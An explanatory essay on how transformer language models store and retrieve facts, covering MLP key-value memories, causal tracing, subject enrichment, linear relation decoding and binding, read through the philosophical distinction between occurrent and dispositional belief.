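# Stored facts and computed content in neural networks: what counts as represented before it is retrieved

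## Weights, activations and the question of what is represented

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a competent model continues with "basketball". The prompt does not contain that word, and a reader who had never heard of Jordan could not work it out from the prompt. In the introductory lesson *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson (2024) concludes from this that the model has stored an association between a specific person and his sport somewhere among its billions of parameters.

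It is less clear how to describe the model before it processes the name. Its parameters are already the same as when it gives the answer, since training fixed them and ordinary use doesn't change them. Yet none of the activations it is computing at that point singles out basketball. Did the model already represent the fact that Jordan plays basketball, or did it only have the means to produce that representation when prompted?

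A similar question arises about human memory. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and philosophers have drawn distinctions to explain in what sense. Applying those distinctions to a neural network takes some care, because researchers can inspect every number in its weights and activations, which nobody can do with a person's memories and thoughts, and because a trained network also supports many conclusions that it may never have computed.

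### How a transformer processes a prompt

Modern language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the list has 12,288 entries. At first the vector depends only on the token. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The cat", where the starting vector for "cat" contains no information about the word before it.

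The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, call the running total for a token its residual stream. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares it to a bank of sliders, each standing for a property that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The layers move the sliders as the token passes through.

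A layer has two main components, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Jordan" can therefore encode that the previous token was "Michael", but the vector at "Michael" is the same whether the next word is "Jordan" or "Jackson". The MLP works on each token's vector separately. MLPs contain most of the model's parameters (about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion, by Sanderson's count), and much of its factual knowledge seems to be stored there, although how they store it is still unclear, according to Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025).

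After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. One run from the tokens to these probabilities is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs another pass. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more passes in which to compute.

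A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, and the residual stream consists of activations. The phrase "before the model retrieves the fact" can therefore refer to two different times. One is before any prompt arrives, when there are no activations. The other is a stage that may occur within a pass, when the token "Jordan" has entered the network but no layer has yet added anything about sport.

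People can't read activations directly, so researchers train probes, which are small separate models that learn to predict some fact of interest from the activations. A well-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Their probes predicted from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

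More recent work applies the same method to agents, which are models that act over many steps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the researchers trained separate probes to read an agent's position on a grid, whether it held a key, and the status of a door. They took readings just before the agent began to reason and again just before it acted. They tested the probes only on task states that were not in the probes' training data, so that a probe could not do well by memorizing states.

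A successful probe does not by itself prove that the network represents what the probe decodes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a hypothetical case in which Othello-GPT's activations record only the list of moves, and the probe itself has learned the rules of Othello and reconstructs the board. The probe would score well even though the network did not represent the board.

Researchers commonly use two safeguards, controls and interventions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses probes on models that read sequences from a hidden random process, to recover from the residual stream how probable each hidden state is, given the sequence so far. When the researchers shuffled these probabilities among the activations, or replaced them with random ones, the fit collapsed, which suggests that the original success did not come from accidental correlations.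 In an intervention, the experimenter overwrites the part of the activations that the probe reads, for example to change a square from black to white, and checks whether the model's moves change to match, as they did in Othello-GPT.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) connects these techniques with two families of theory about what makes an internal state represent something. Information theories hold that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and probes test for that correlation. Use theories hold that what a state represents depends on its effects on further processing and behaviour, which interventions test. Theories that combine the two have become more common because correlation works poorly for abstract concepts and use alone often leaves a state's content indeterminate.

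### Four kinds of content

The content of a representation is what it represents to be the case, usually expressed by a clause beginning with "that", such as "that the key is in the chest" or "that Jordan plays basketball". When a model processes a prompt, the content at issue can come from several sources, and it is easy to draw wrong conclusions about what the model represents by mixing up these sources.

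Some content is stated in the prompt. If a story opens with "The key is in the chest", the model only has to register that statement. In a 2021 experiment that Chalmers discusses, Belinda Li and colleagues probed a network for statements of this sort and could determine from its activations whether the chest contained the key in the story.

The model has to work out other content from the prompt. A list of Othello moves does not explicitly show whether there is a black piece on square e4, but the moves and the rules of the game together determine this. Such content is input-specific, because a different list of moves can give a different board.

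Recalled content comes from the weights. A question about where the Eiffel Tower stands does not mention Paris, so a model that answers it correctly got the city from what it learned in training. The Jordan prompt is another example of recall.

Some content follows from facts the model can recall, but the model has not yet derived it. Suppose a model can recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France. It follows that the tower is in the capital of France. If the model retrieves only one of the two facts in a pass, it has not derived that conclusion in that pass, and it may never have derived it in any pass.

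The weights contribute to both input-specific and recalled content, so distinguishing the two takes some care. Othello-GPT has the rules of Othello only in its weights and could not work out a board without those rules, but the weights determine nothing about the board in a particular game until the moves arrive. When a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is, its weights already determine which city it will name, and the prompt only retrieves it. The puzzle about what a model represents beforehand therefore concerns recalled and underived content in particular, since nobody supposes that Othello-GPT represented the position in a game before it had seen any of the moves.

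### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers have mostly treated this puzzle as one about belief, the attitude of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) approaches it through a more general contrast between dispositions and occurrences. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" describes a disposition and can be true while Corina is asleep, unlike "Corina is running a six-minute mile", which describes an occurrence. Similarly, salt is disposed to dissolve in water even when none is dissolving.

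The two sorts of statement are nevertheless connected. A dispositional statement implies that something would happen in suitable circumstances. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" is therefore false if there are no conditions under which she would actually do it.

The entry then gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently only when circumstances bring it to mind, which is rare, but his dispositional belief persists. Some sources, including the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, use "standing" instead of "dispositional". The encyclopedia adds that standing beliefs differ in how easily they come to mind and in which cues prompt them.

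The same distinction applies to content in general, whether or not we call the state that carries it a belief. Occurrent content is active in a system at a given time. Dispositional content is inactive but would become active under suitable conditions.

A common way to picture the difference between dispositional and occurrent belief is what the Stanford entry calls the warehouse model, which treats memory as a store of representations. On this model, Harry's memory contains a representation with the content that plaid ties are hideous. While it stays in storage, he believes it dispositionally. When he retrieves it for reasoning or planning, he believes it occurrently, and when he moves on to another topic, it returns to storage.

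The picture is easy to grasp, but it adds to the bare distinction the assumption that what persists between the occasions is an item with the same content as the later thought. Corina's case shows that a disposition need not work like that. When she is asleep, she has the muscles, lungs and training that will let her run the mile, but there is no stored run inside her.

The warehouse model also does not easily account for content that has not yet been derived. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States and presumably have not stored the answer, but they would deny it at once if asked. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit or implicit. Some also call them dispositional, but the Stanford entry warns that this invites confusion, because Harry's stored belief is called dispositional in a different sense.

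### The proposed mapping

A neural network's activations come and go with each prompt, while its weights persist. This seems to offer a literal version of the contrast, so several philosophers have proposed that occurrent states correspond to activations and dispositional states to weights. Their proposals are brief and differ on what the weights contain.

Chalmers explains propositional attitudes as attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards a proposition, for instance that Paris is the capital of France. In two parenthetical remarks, he writes that a network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional attitudes, which are typically inactive but can be activated. He does not think that this requires the network to have a mind. He allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have, in so far as it registers one temperature and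 aims at another. On his view, then, the weights encode attitudes, at least in this thin sense.

Goldstein and Levinstein identify occurrent representations with activations and dispositional representations with weights in response to an objection. Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A deployed model's weights no longer change, which might suggest that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations respond to evidence in the prompt, even though its weights do not. Helton's argument could then allow a model to have occurrent beliefs while denying it dispositional ones.

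The weights would then have an intermediate status, holding fixed dispositional representations that guide inference and action without being beliefs. Elsewhere in the same work, Goldstein and Levinstein's main hypothesis is only about activations. It holds that activations refer to objects and have truth conditions, so they can be true or false depending on how the world is. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the weights as encoding the model's learned knowledge, but they base their case for representation on experiments with activations.

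Beckmann's version describes the mechanism in the most detail. He explains how a pattern in the activations can trigger associations held in the weights, so that the pattern for Michael Jordan brings up the pattern for basketball. He considers the association dispositional because it exists whether or not the network is processing anything about Jordan. He suggests "a natural mapping" on which occurrent beliefs correspond to features in the activations and dispositional beliefs to associations in the weights. He credits the suggestion to Iwan Williams, says only what would follow if the mapping holds, and leaves its careful examination to future work. He adds that earlier discussions of belief in language models dealt with occurrent beliefs because those are the ones probes can find.

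An attitude, a representation and an association are not obviously the same kind of thing. Harry's warehouse contains an item with the content that plaid ties are hideous. An association between two patterns might be an item of that kind, or it might be more like Corina's muscles.

### Does everything the model represents appear in its activations?

The Jordan prompt challenges the thesis that a network's activations contain everything it represents about its input. The thesis is attractive because the network computes its activations in response to the input, whereas its weights are the same for every input. Probes, the standard tool for finding out what a model represents, also read activations. If the thesis is true, an observer who could read all of a network's activations could find everything it represents about the prompt.

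It also bears on Chalmers's proposal that researchers build thought-logging systems, which would list an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. He points out that a complete list may be impossible, because a system that believes some proposition *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, *p or q* for every proposition *q*, and there are infinitely many of those. One remedy he considers is to log only occurrent attitudes. If the mapping is right, such a log would record what is in the activations and omit whatever the model holds only in its weights. He also considers logging the most significant attitudes, or searching for those that meet a given criterion, and either of these could also include dispositional content.

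Whether the thesis is true depends first on what "represents" means. In the active sense, a network represents something only while it has an active state with that content. In the standing sense, it also represents what it has stored but isn't currently using, as Harry holds his view of plaid ties while he thinks about something else. People constantly use the standing sense when they talk about each other, while neural network researchers tend to use the active one. Chalmers notes that people in AI also commonly call any internal pattern of activity a "representation", whether or not it stands for anything.

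Those who accept the standing sense disagree about what it requires. Representationalists about belief require an internal representation with the right content, kept available for use. Dispositionalists require only the right pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford entry illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Dispositionalists would credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals without knowing what is inside his head. By that standard, a model that reliably answers questions about Jordan's sport meets at least part of the requirement, wherever the answer comes from. A representationalist will want to know whether the weights contain anything with the content that Jordan plays basketball.

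"About its input" is also ambiguous. The input is a string of tokens, so the phrase might mean content about that text, such as what it states, who owns what in the story, or where the pieces stand after the moves it lists. It might also mean content about the things the text mentions. The fact that Jordan plays basketball, for example, is about a man and would be true even if nobody had typed the prompt. Chalmers raises a related question when he asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He calls it tricky, though he thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

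If "represents" has its active sense, the thesis is close to true by definition, however one understands "about its input", because any active content is in the activations. If "represents" has its standing sense, the meaning of "about its input" matters. The thesis is plausible if the phrase means content about the text. Training fixed the weights before the prompt arrived, so they hold nothing about that prompt in particular unless it repeats something from the training data. Whatever the model has registered about this story or this game must therefore be in the activations. It is uncertain, though, what to say about consequences of the story that no layer has computed.

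The thesis is in doubt for content about the things that the text mentions. Partway through the forward pass, the model has processed the name "Michael Jordan" in the prompt, but its layers have not yet added anything about sport. No activation yet contains the fact that Jordan played basketball, which the weights will supply a few layers later. If the weights already represent this fact, the thesis is false at that stage.

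It could also be false at the end of the pass. A model may associate Jordan with the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well as with basketball, but it can answer a question about his sport without the other associations. Only experiments can settle whether it brings them into the activations anyway.

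## How a stored fact is retrieved

Most experiments on factual recall use prompts like the one about Jordan, which name a subject (Michael Jordan), then express a relation (plays the sport of), and stop just before the attribute that completes the fact (basketball). Because attention only passes information forwards, what the model computes at the token "Jordan" can't depend on the words that follow. If basketball appears in the activations at that token, the model has retrieved it before the prompt has specified which fact is needed.

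Researchers pieced together the following account mainly by studying small models between 2020 and 2024. The name "Michael Jordan" consists of two tokens, and neither identifies the man by itself. An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP layers can respond to the two together. Those layers then add his attributes, such as his sport and team, to the activations at "Jordan", a step known as subject enrichment. Information about the relation travels separately to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation from the activations at "Jordan" and write it into the last position.

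Retrieval can go wrong as early as the step that joins the tokens of a name into one entity. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) estimated which words the activations at a name would lead a model to produce, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The last few tokens of a name seem to largely determine which entity the model represents. A model could therefore have facts about the actor in its weights and still retrieve facts about the rabbi when given the actor's name.

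### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer consists of two large matrices of weights with a simple function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first matrix as a set of keys and the second as a set of values. Leaving out some constants, the layer then computes

output = Σᵢ s(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and each key kᵢ is a vector of the same length. The dot product kᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x contains the pattern that the key matches. The activation function s is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number determines how much of the value vector vᵢ goes into the output.

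A toy example shows how this can store a fact. Suppose that each token's vector had only five entries, standing for "Michael", "Jordan", basketball, Chicago and the Middle East. The layer has two keys and two values:

k₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and v₁ = (0, 0, 3, 2, 0)

k₂ = (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 3)

The key k₁ matches "Jordan" preceded by "Michael". The key k₂ matches "Jordan" without "Michael", as in the name of the country. When the model reads "Michael Jordan", an attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" before this layer, so the layer's input is x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The dot products are k₁ · x = 1 + 1 = 2 and k₂ · x = −1 + 1 = 0, and ReLU leaves both unchanged. The output is 2v₁ + 0v₂ = (0, 0, 6, 4, 0). The layer adds this to the residual stream, which becomes (1, 1, 6, 4, 0), so basketball and Chicago are now in the activations.

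With these numbers, the layer gives the wrong output for the country. Its input is x = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so both dot products equal 1 and the output is (0, 0, 3, 2, 3), which links the kingdom of Jordan to basketball as strongly as to the Middle East. Real layers can prevent this with a bias, a learned constant added to each dot product before applying s. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes biases in its version of the formula. If k₁ has a bias of −1 and k₂ has none, the output for the country is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3), while the output for Michael Jordan is still (0, 0, 3, 2, 0).

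The 3 for basketball is one of the layer's weights, and it enters the activations only when some x matches k₁. Only the pairing with k₁ connects v₁ to Jordan, so v₁ alone doesn't identify who plays basketball. The layer also adds basketball and Chicago together, because the calculation at this position receives no input from a later question.

Beckmann points out that, in the simplest case, a single weight could hold such an association. But real models represent far more features than they have neurons, and they spread each feature over many neurons. He argues that the mechanism still works in this case. The associations are then between directions in activation space, and many weights jointly encode each association.

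To find out what a trained model had learned, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

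The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top token with the word that followed the passage that most activated the matching key. In the first ten layers the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected from random guessing.

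A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the memories in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual memory. The toy example is therefore misleading in giving basketball its own value. In a trained model, a layer's output is usually a sum of hundreds of values, few of which would be recognizable as part of a fact.

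### Causal tracing

The key-value reading does not specify where in a forward pass a given fact appears. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated this with a method they called causal tracing. They tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

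The researchers ran each prompt normally and recorded all the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one vector, for one token at one layer, to its value in the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that vector must have carried something the model needed for the answer.

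The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had not expected such a strong effect there, halfway through the prompt and well before the final layers. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but that was unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there.

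They then restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately. At the end of the name, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. In another test, when they held the MLP layers at that position in their corrupted state, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. One would expect this if the early vector contained only the identity of the Space Needle and the MLP layers then added what the model needs to answer "Seattle".

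Causal tracing shows which vectors matter for the answer, but not exactly what they contain. It is also a poor guide to which weights store a fact, since Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that they could change a model's answer by editing weights in layers that tracing had not picked out. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. They also preferred to treat the second matrix of an MLP as a single memory that maps many input patterns to their associated outputs, rather than each neuron as a separate memory.

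### What reading a name adds

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) looked more directly at what the activations contain once the model has read the name. It tested the same GPT-2 model and GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which that model completed correctly.

They ranked the whole vocabulary by treating the vector at the last token of the name as if the model had to produce its next word from it. They then measured the attributes rate, which is the percentage of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, and was much lower at other positions in the prompt. Before any layer had processed the name, the average of its starting vectors had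 a rate of only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

For Joe Montana, a former American football player, the tokens from GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the tokens from GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment evidently brings up loose associations along with facts, and the automatic count does not distinguish tokens that reflect a true belief about the subject from those that just reflect a related topic.

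The researchers then switched off components at this position, ten consecutive layers at a time. The attributes rate fell by about 88 per cent on average without the early MLP layers, and by less than 30 per cent without attention. As in causal tracing, the MLP layers contribute most, but the earliest ones appear to matter more than causal tracing suggested.

An attributes rate of 50 per cent means that about half of the top 50 tokens are related to the person, not that half of what the model has stored about them is in the activations. A model might have hundreds of facts about Montana in its weights, and the rate would not show which of them were missing from the activations.

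Another of their measurements roughly indicates how strongly a particular attribute is present. When attention later extracted the correct attribute, that attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 in the activations at the name, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A random token would have an average rank of about 25,000, so the attribute ranked well above chance but was seldom prominent. The method is only approximate, especially in the early layers, because the model does not normally produce words from these intermediate vectors.

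### How the relation selects an attribute

Geva and colleagues traced the rest of the process by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring the effect on the answer. When they prevented the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

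The researchers also examined what each attention layer added to the last position. For 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's addition. For MLP layers at the same position, the figure was only 31.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced the enriched activations at the name with activations from earlier in the same pass, attention produced the answer up to 50 per cent less often. The attention heads therefore depend on enrichment, at least for many facts.

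Attention heads may also supply facts from their own weights. For 30.2 per cent of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject directly to the attribute. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. Such a head could produce the attribute from the subject's identity alone, even if the MLP layers had not already added the attribute.

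Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a route in which retrieval happens even later. They studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in models from a small, 12-layer GPT-2 to Llama-2 with seven billion parameters. In the GPT-2 model, two attention heads copied the country's name to the last position, where it became noticeable in layer 9. The capital overtook it in layer 10. The researchers attribute this change mainly to a late MLP layer, which in effect applies a "get the capital of" function to "France". One of the two heads could also turn countries into capitals by itself.

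On this account, the model does not need to have Paris in its activations when it reads "France", because it can retrieve the capital after it begins using the relation. The results do not rule out early enrichment, since a model can have several ways to reach the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that models normally have several. They found several mechanisms in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured how much each component raised or lowered the score of each possible next word.

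Some attention heads, called subject heads, attend mainly to the subject's name and pass on attributes of that subject. Others, called relation heads, attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of many answers of the right type. The model adds up all these contributions. If the question is which country the Colosseum is in, subject heads might favour "Rome" and "Italy", while relation heads favour countries such as "Spain" and "Italy". "Italy" gets the highest total score because both kinds of head favour it.

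This shows why attributes irrelevant to the question can reach positions after the name. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still extracted "basketball" and raised its score at the last position. Chughtai and colleagues say that these heads "misfire", since their output depends on the person named and largely not on the question. They used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the existence of these mechanisms than for how often models rely on them.

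### Linear relation decoding

If enrichment puts an attribute into the activations at a name, the later layers should have little left to do. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula could replace them:

o ≈ βWs + b

In this formula, s is the vector at the last token of the name, taken from an intermediate layer, and o approximates the final vector from which the model predicts the attribute. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix W and vector b. The researchers estimated them from eight examples by calculating how the model's final vector changes when s changes slightly. β, a number greater than 1, corrects for a tendency to underestimate these changes.

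They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, and reported most results for GPT-J. Using only facts that the model got right, they checked how often the formula predicted the same first token as the full model. For almost half of the relations, the two predictions matched in more than 60 per cent of cases. The formula did much worse when they applied it to the name's starting vectors, before enrichment.

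Inverting the formula also shows how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits often succeeded, which suggests that the model uses the information the formula extracts. But for the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model's answers more than 6 per cent of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Retrieving those names may depend on more complicated processing across several layers.

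The formula can also recover an attribute that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The true answer was the model's top prediction for only 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the formula to the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first for 54 per cent of the prompts and was among the top three for 71 per cent.

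These results suggest that facts such as London being the capital of England are often available at the name even when the model outputs something else. But they don't prove that "London" was already in the activations. A matrix can store associations, as in the memory that Meng and colleagues describe, and the researchers derived W from the model's later layers, so some of the link from England to London could be in W.

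Later work has shown that the success of such formulas depends on more than the relation. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested the idea with a different probing method on four datasets. They found that how well it held varied by model and layer, and that rewording the relation could change the result. Merullo and colleagues (2025) reported that linear formulas work better when the subject and the attribute often occur together in the training data.

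Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of the formula contributes. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B identified both cities correctly. The formula for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. It still gave the capital for 12 countries when they replaced its country-dependent part with the one from the formula for largest cities. The constant part alone gave no capitals. Apparently, the same information about a country can be used to answer both questions, with the relation determining which city is retrieved. The experiment is small, and the original formula failed for almost half the countries.

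### Which parts of the account hold up in newer models

Most of the early evidence comes from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated some of the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the GPT and LLaMA models, causal tracing again pointed to early MLP layers at the end of the name. In the Qwen models, early attention layers seemed to matter more. The DeepSeek model they report on in detail showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is built on Qwen, so it adds little independent support.

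Their methods did not agree perfectly. Restoring the early attention layers in Qwen had a large effect, but leaving them corrupted while restoring everything else hardly made a difference. The researchers concluded that this second test had not suppressed attention enough. When they set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, attention again appeared more important than the MLP layers. The four models they discuss in detail have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger Qwen models might behave differently. The study mainly raises doubts about which component enriches the name. The information still appears at the end of the name, before the model has processed the relation.

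Retrieval can also be simpler. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained small one-layer models on artificial facts. Each subject's starting vector came to contain all its attributes, and a linear map for each relation could read them almost perfectly. The MLP learned to select the attribute that matched the relation. To test this, the researchers randomly reassigned the facts, wrote the new ones into the starting vectors and left the MLP unchanged. It still selected the right attribute in a substantial share of cases.

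In such a model, everything stored about a subject becomes active as soon as its token enters the network. The task is harder for large language models because names often consist of several tokens that also occur in other names. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two arrangements are compatible in these models. The early and middle layers could look up attributes and add them to the name's activations, and the relation could then select among those attributes.

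Tools for examining trained models have also improved. Beckmann cites Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing among the recent work on recall. It uses transcoders, which break down an MLP's computation into interpretable features, even when each feature is spread over many neurons. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a given activation what the model is disposed to output. Rohweder and colleagues adapted this lens to measure what a name evokes before any question appears.

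### Which attributes appear before the question

Rohweder and colleagues put each name in place of the braces in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". Their lens estimates how the activations at the name, in one layer chosen in advance, would affect the model's next word. They built the lens without any information about particular relations, so if the correct capital, sport or mother's name ranks highly, the name itself must evoke it to some extent.

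As a separate check, they had the model generate open-ended text about each subject and recorded whether the correct attribute appeared in it. The table gives both results for 12 relations in OLMo-3-7B.

| Subject and attribute | Attribute appears in the model's free text | Attribute is among the lens's top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| City and its country | 96% | 71% |
| Athlete and sport | 69% | 36% |
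| Landmark and its country | 56% | 30% |
| Country and capital | 29% | 42% |
| Person and occupation | 25% | 12% |
| Company and headquarters | 23% | 2% |
| Product and company | 22% | 19% |
| Country and largest city | 21% | 42% |
| Country and currency | 20% | 3% |
| Person and father | 11% | 1% |
| Person and mother | 10% | 1% |
| Superhero and archenemy | 6% | 1% |

Reading a city's name usually evokes its country, and reading an athlete's name often evokes the sport, but reading a person's name hardly ever evokes the mother's name. The figures for countries rest on only about 24 examples. The study also doesn't seem to have excluded facts that the model had never learned, which would lower the rates for obscure subjects and for relations such as parents.

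The lens also predicted how well linear formulas would work. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank of the model's own answer in the lens had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success for that relation, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. In the six other models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The attributes rate that Geva and colleagues introduced did not predict the formulas' success, with correlations close to zero or negative in all seven models. Evidently, a name's activations can contain many related words without making any particular attribute easy to extract.

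Reading a name makes some of the stored facts about its bearer occurrent, in the previous section's terms, while others remain dispositional. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", basketball probably becomes active to some degree, whatever the rest of the prompt is about. His mother's name probably doesn't, at least not prominently. If the model can produce her name, it may have to retrieve it from its weights after processing the relation "mother", for instance through a late attention head or MLP layer.

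These measurements can't sharply separate the two groups. An attribute ranked sixth counts as missing from the top five, although it may be almost as active as the one ranked fifth. The neutral prompt also favours attributes that people would call noteworthy. Rohweder and colleagues observe that few people are known for their gender, yet the activations may encode it well. The lens also takes into account how later layers would transform the activations, so a high rank could partly reflect what those layers supply. Scoring by single tokens makes some answers hard to judge. When the model had to say where 91 people had studied, it answered "University" for 54 of them, which reveals very little about whether it had retrieved the right university.

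## How retrieving a fact differs from computing something about the prompt

Given the prompt "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", a model can output Greg's job. Its weights can't contain the answer, because this Greg exists only in these two sentences. The model has to compute which job goes with which name, and the result is input-specific content.

One way to distinguish content computed from the prompt from recalled content is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. If someone rewrites the story to make Greg the physicist, what the model represents about Greg must change if it follows the text. If someone rewrites a story about Michael Jordan to change what he eats for breakfast or which street he lives on, the weights will still link him to basketball. This test works only if the subject stays the same, because replacing Jordan's name with a tennis player's would also change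 the sport the model retrieves, but only by triggering a different association.

The reverse test keeps the prompt the same and changes the weights. An edit that links Jordan to baseball changes what the model recalls about him, but it doesn't change Greg's profession, which the model gets from the prompt.

### Binding names to attributes

Some questions need both a stored fact and something computed from the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told models that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to recall the capital of Thailand and keep track of which person goes with which country, a task known as binding. Feng and Steinhardt point out that binding must happen in the activations, because the pairing first appears in the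 prompt.

They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. It works like a cloakroom ticket, which shows that a coat belongs to someone without describing either of them. In simplified notation:

activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The vectors f(name) and g(country) encode the particular person and country, while b(k) and c(k) encode the label. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose label matches Bob's.

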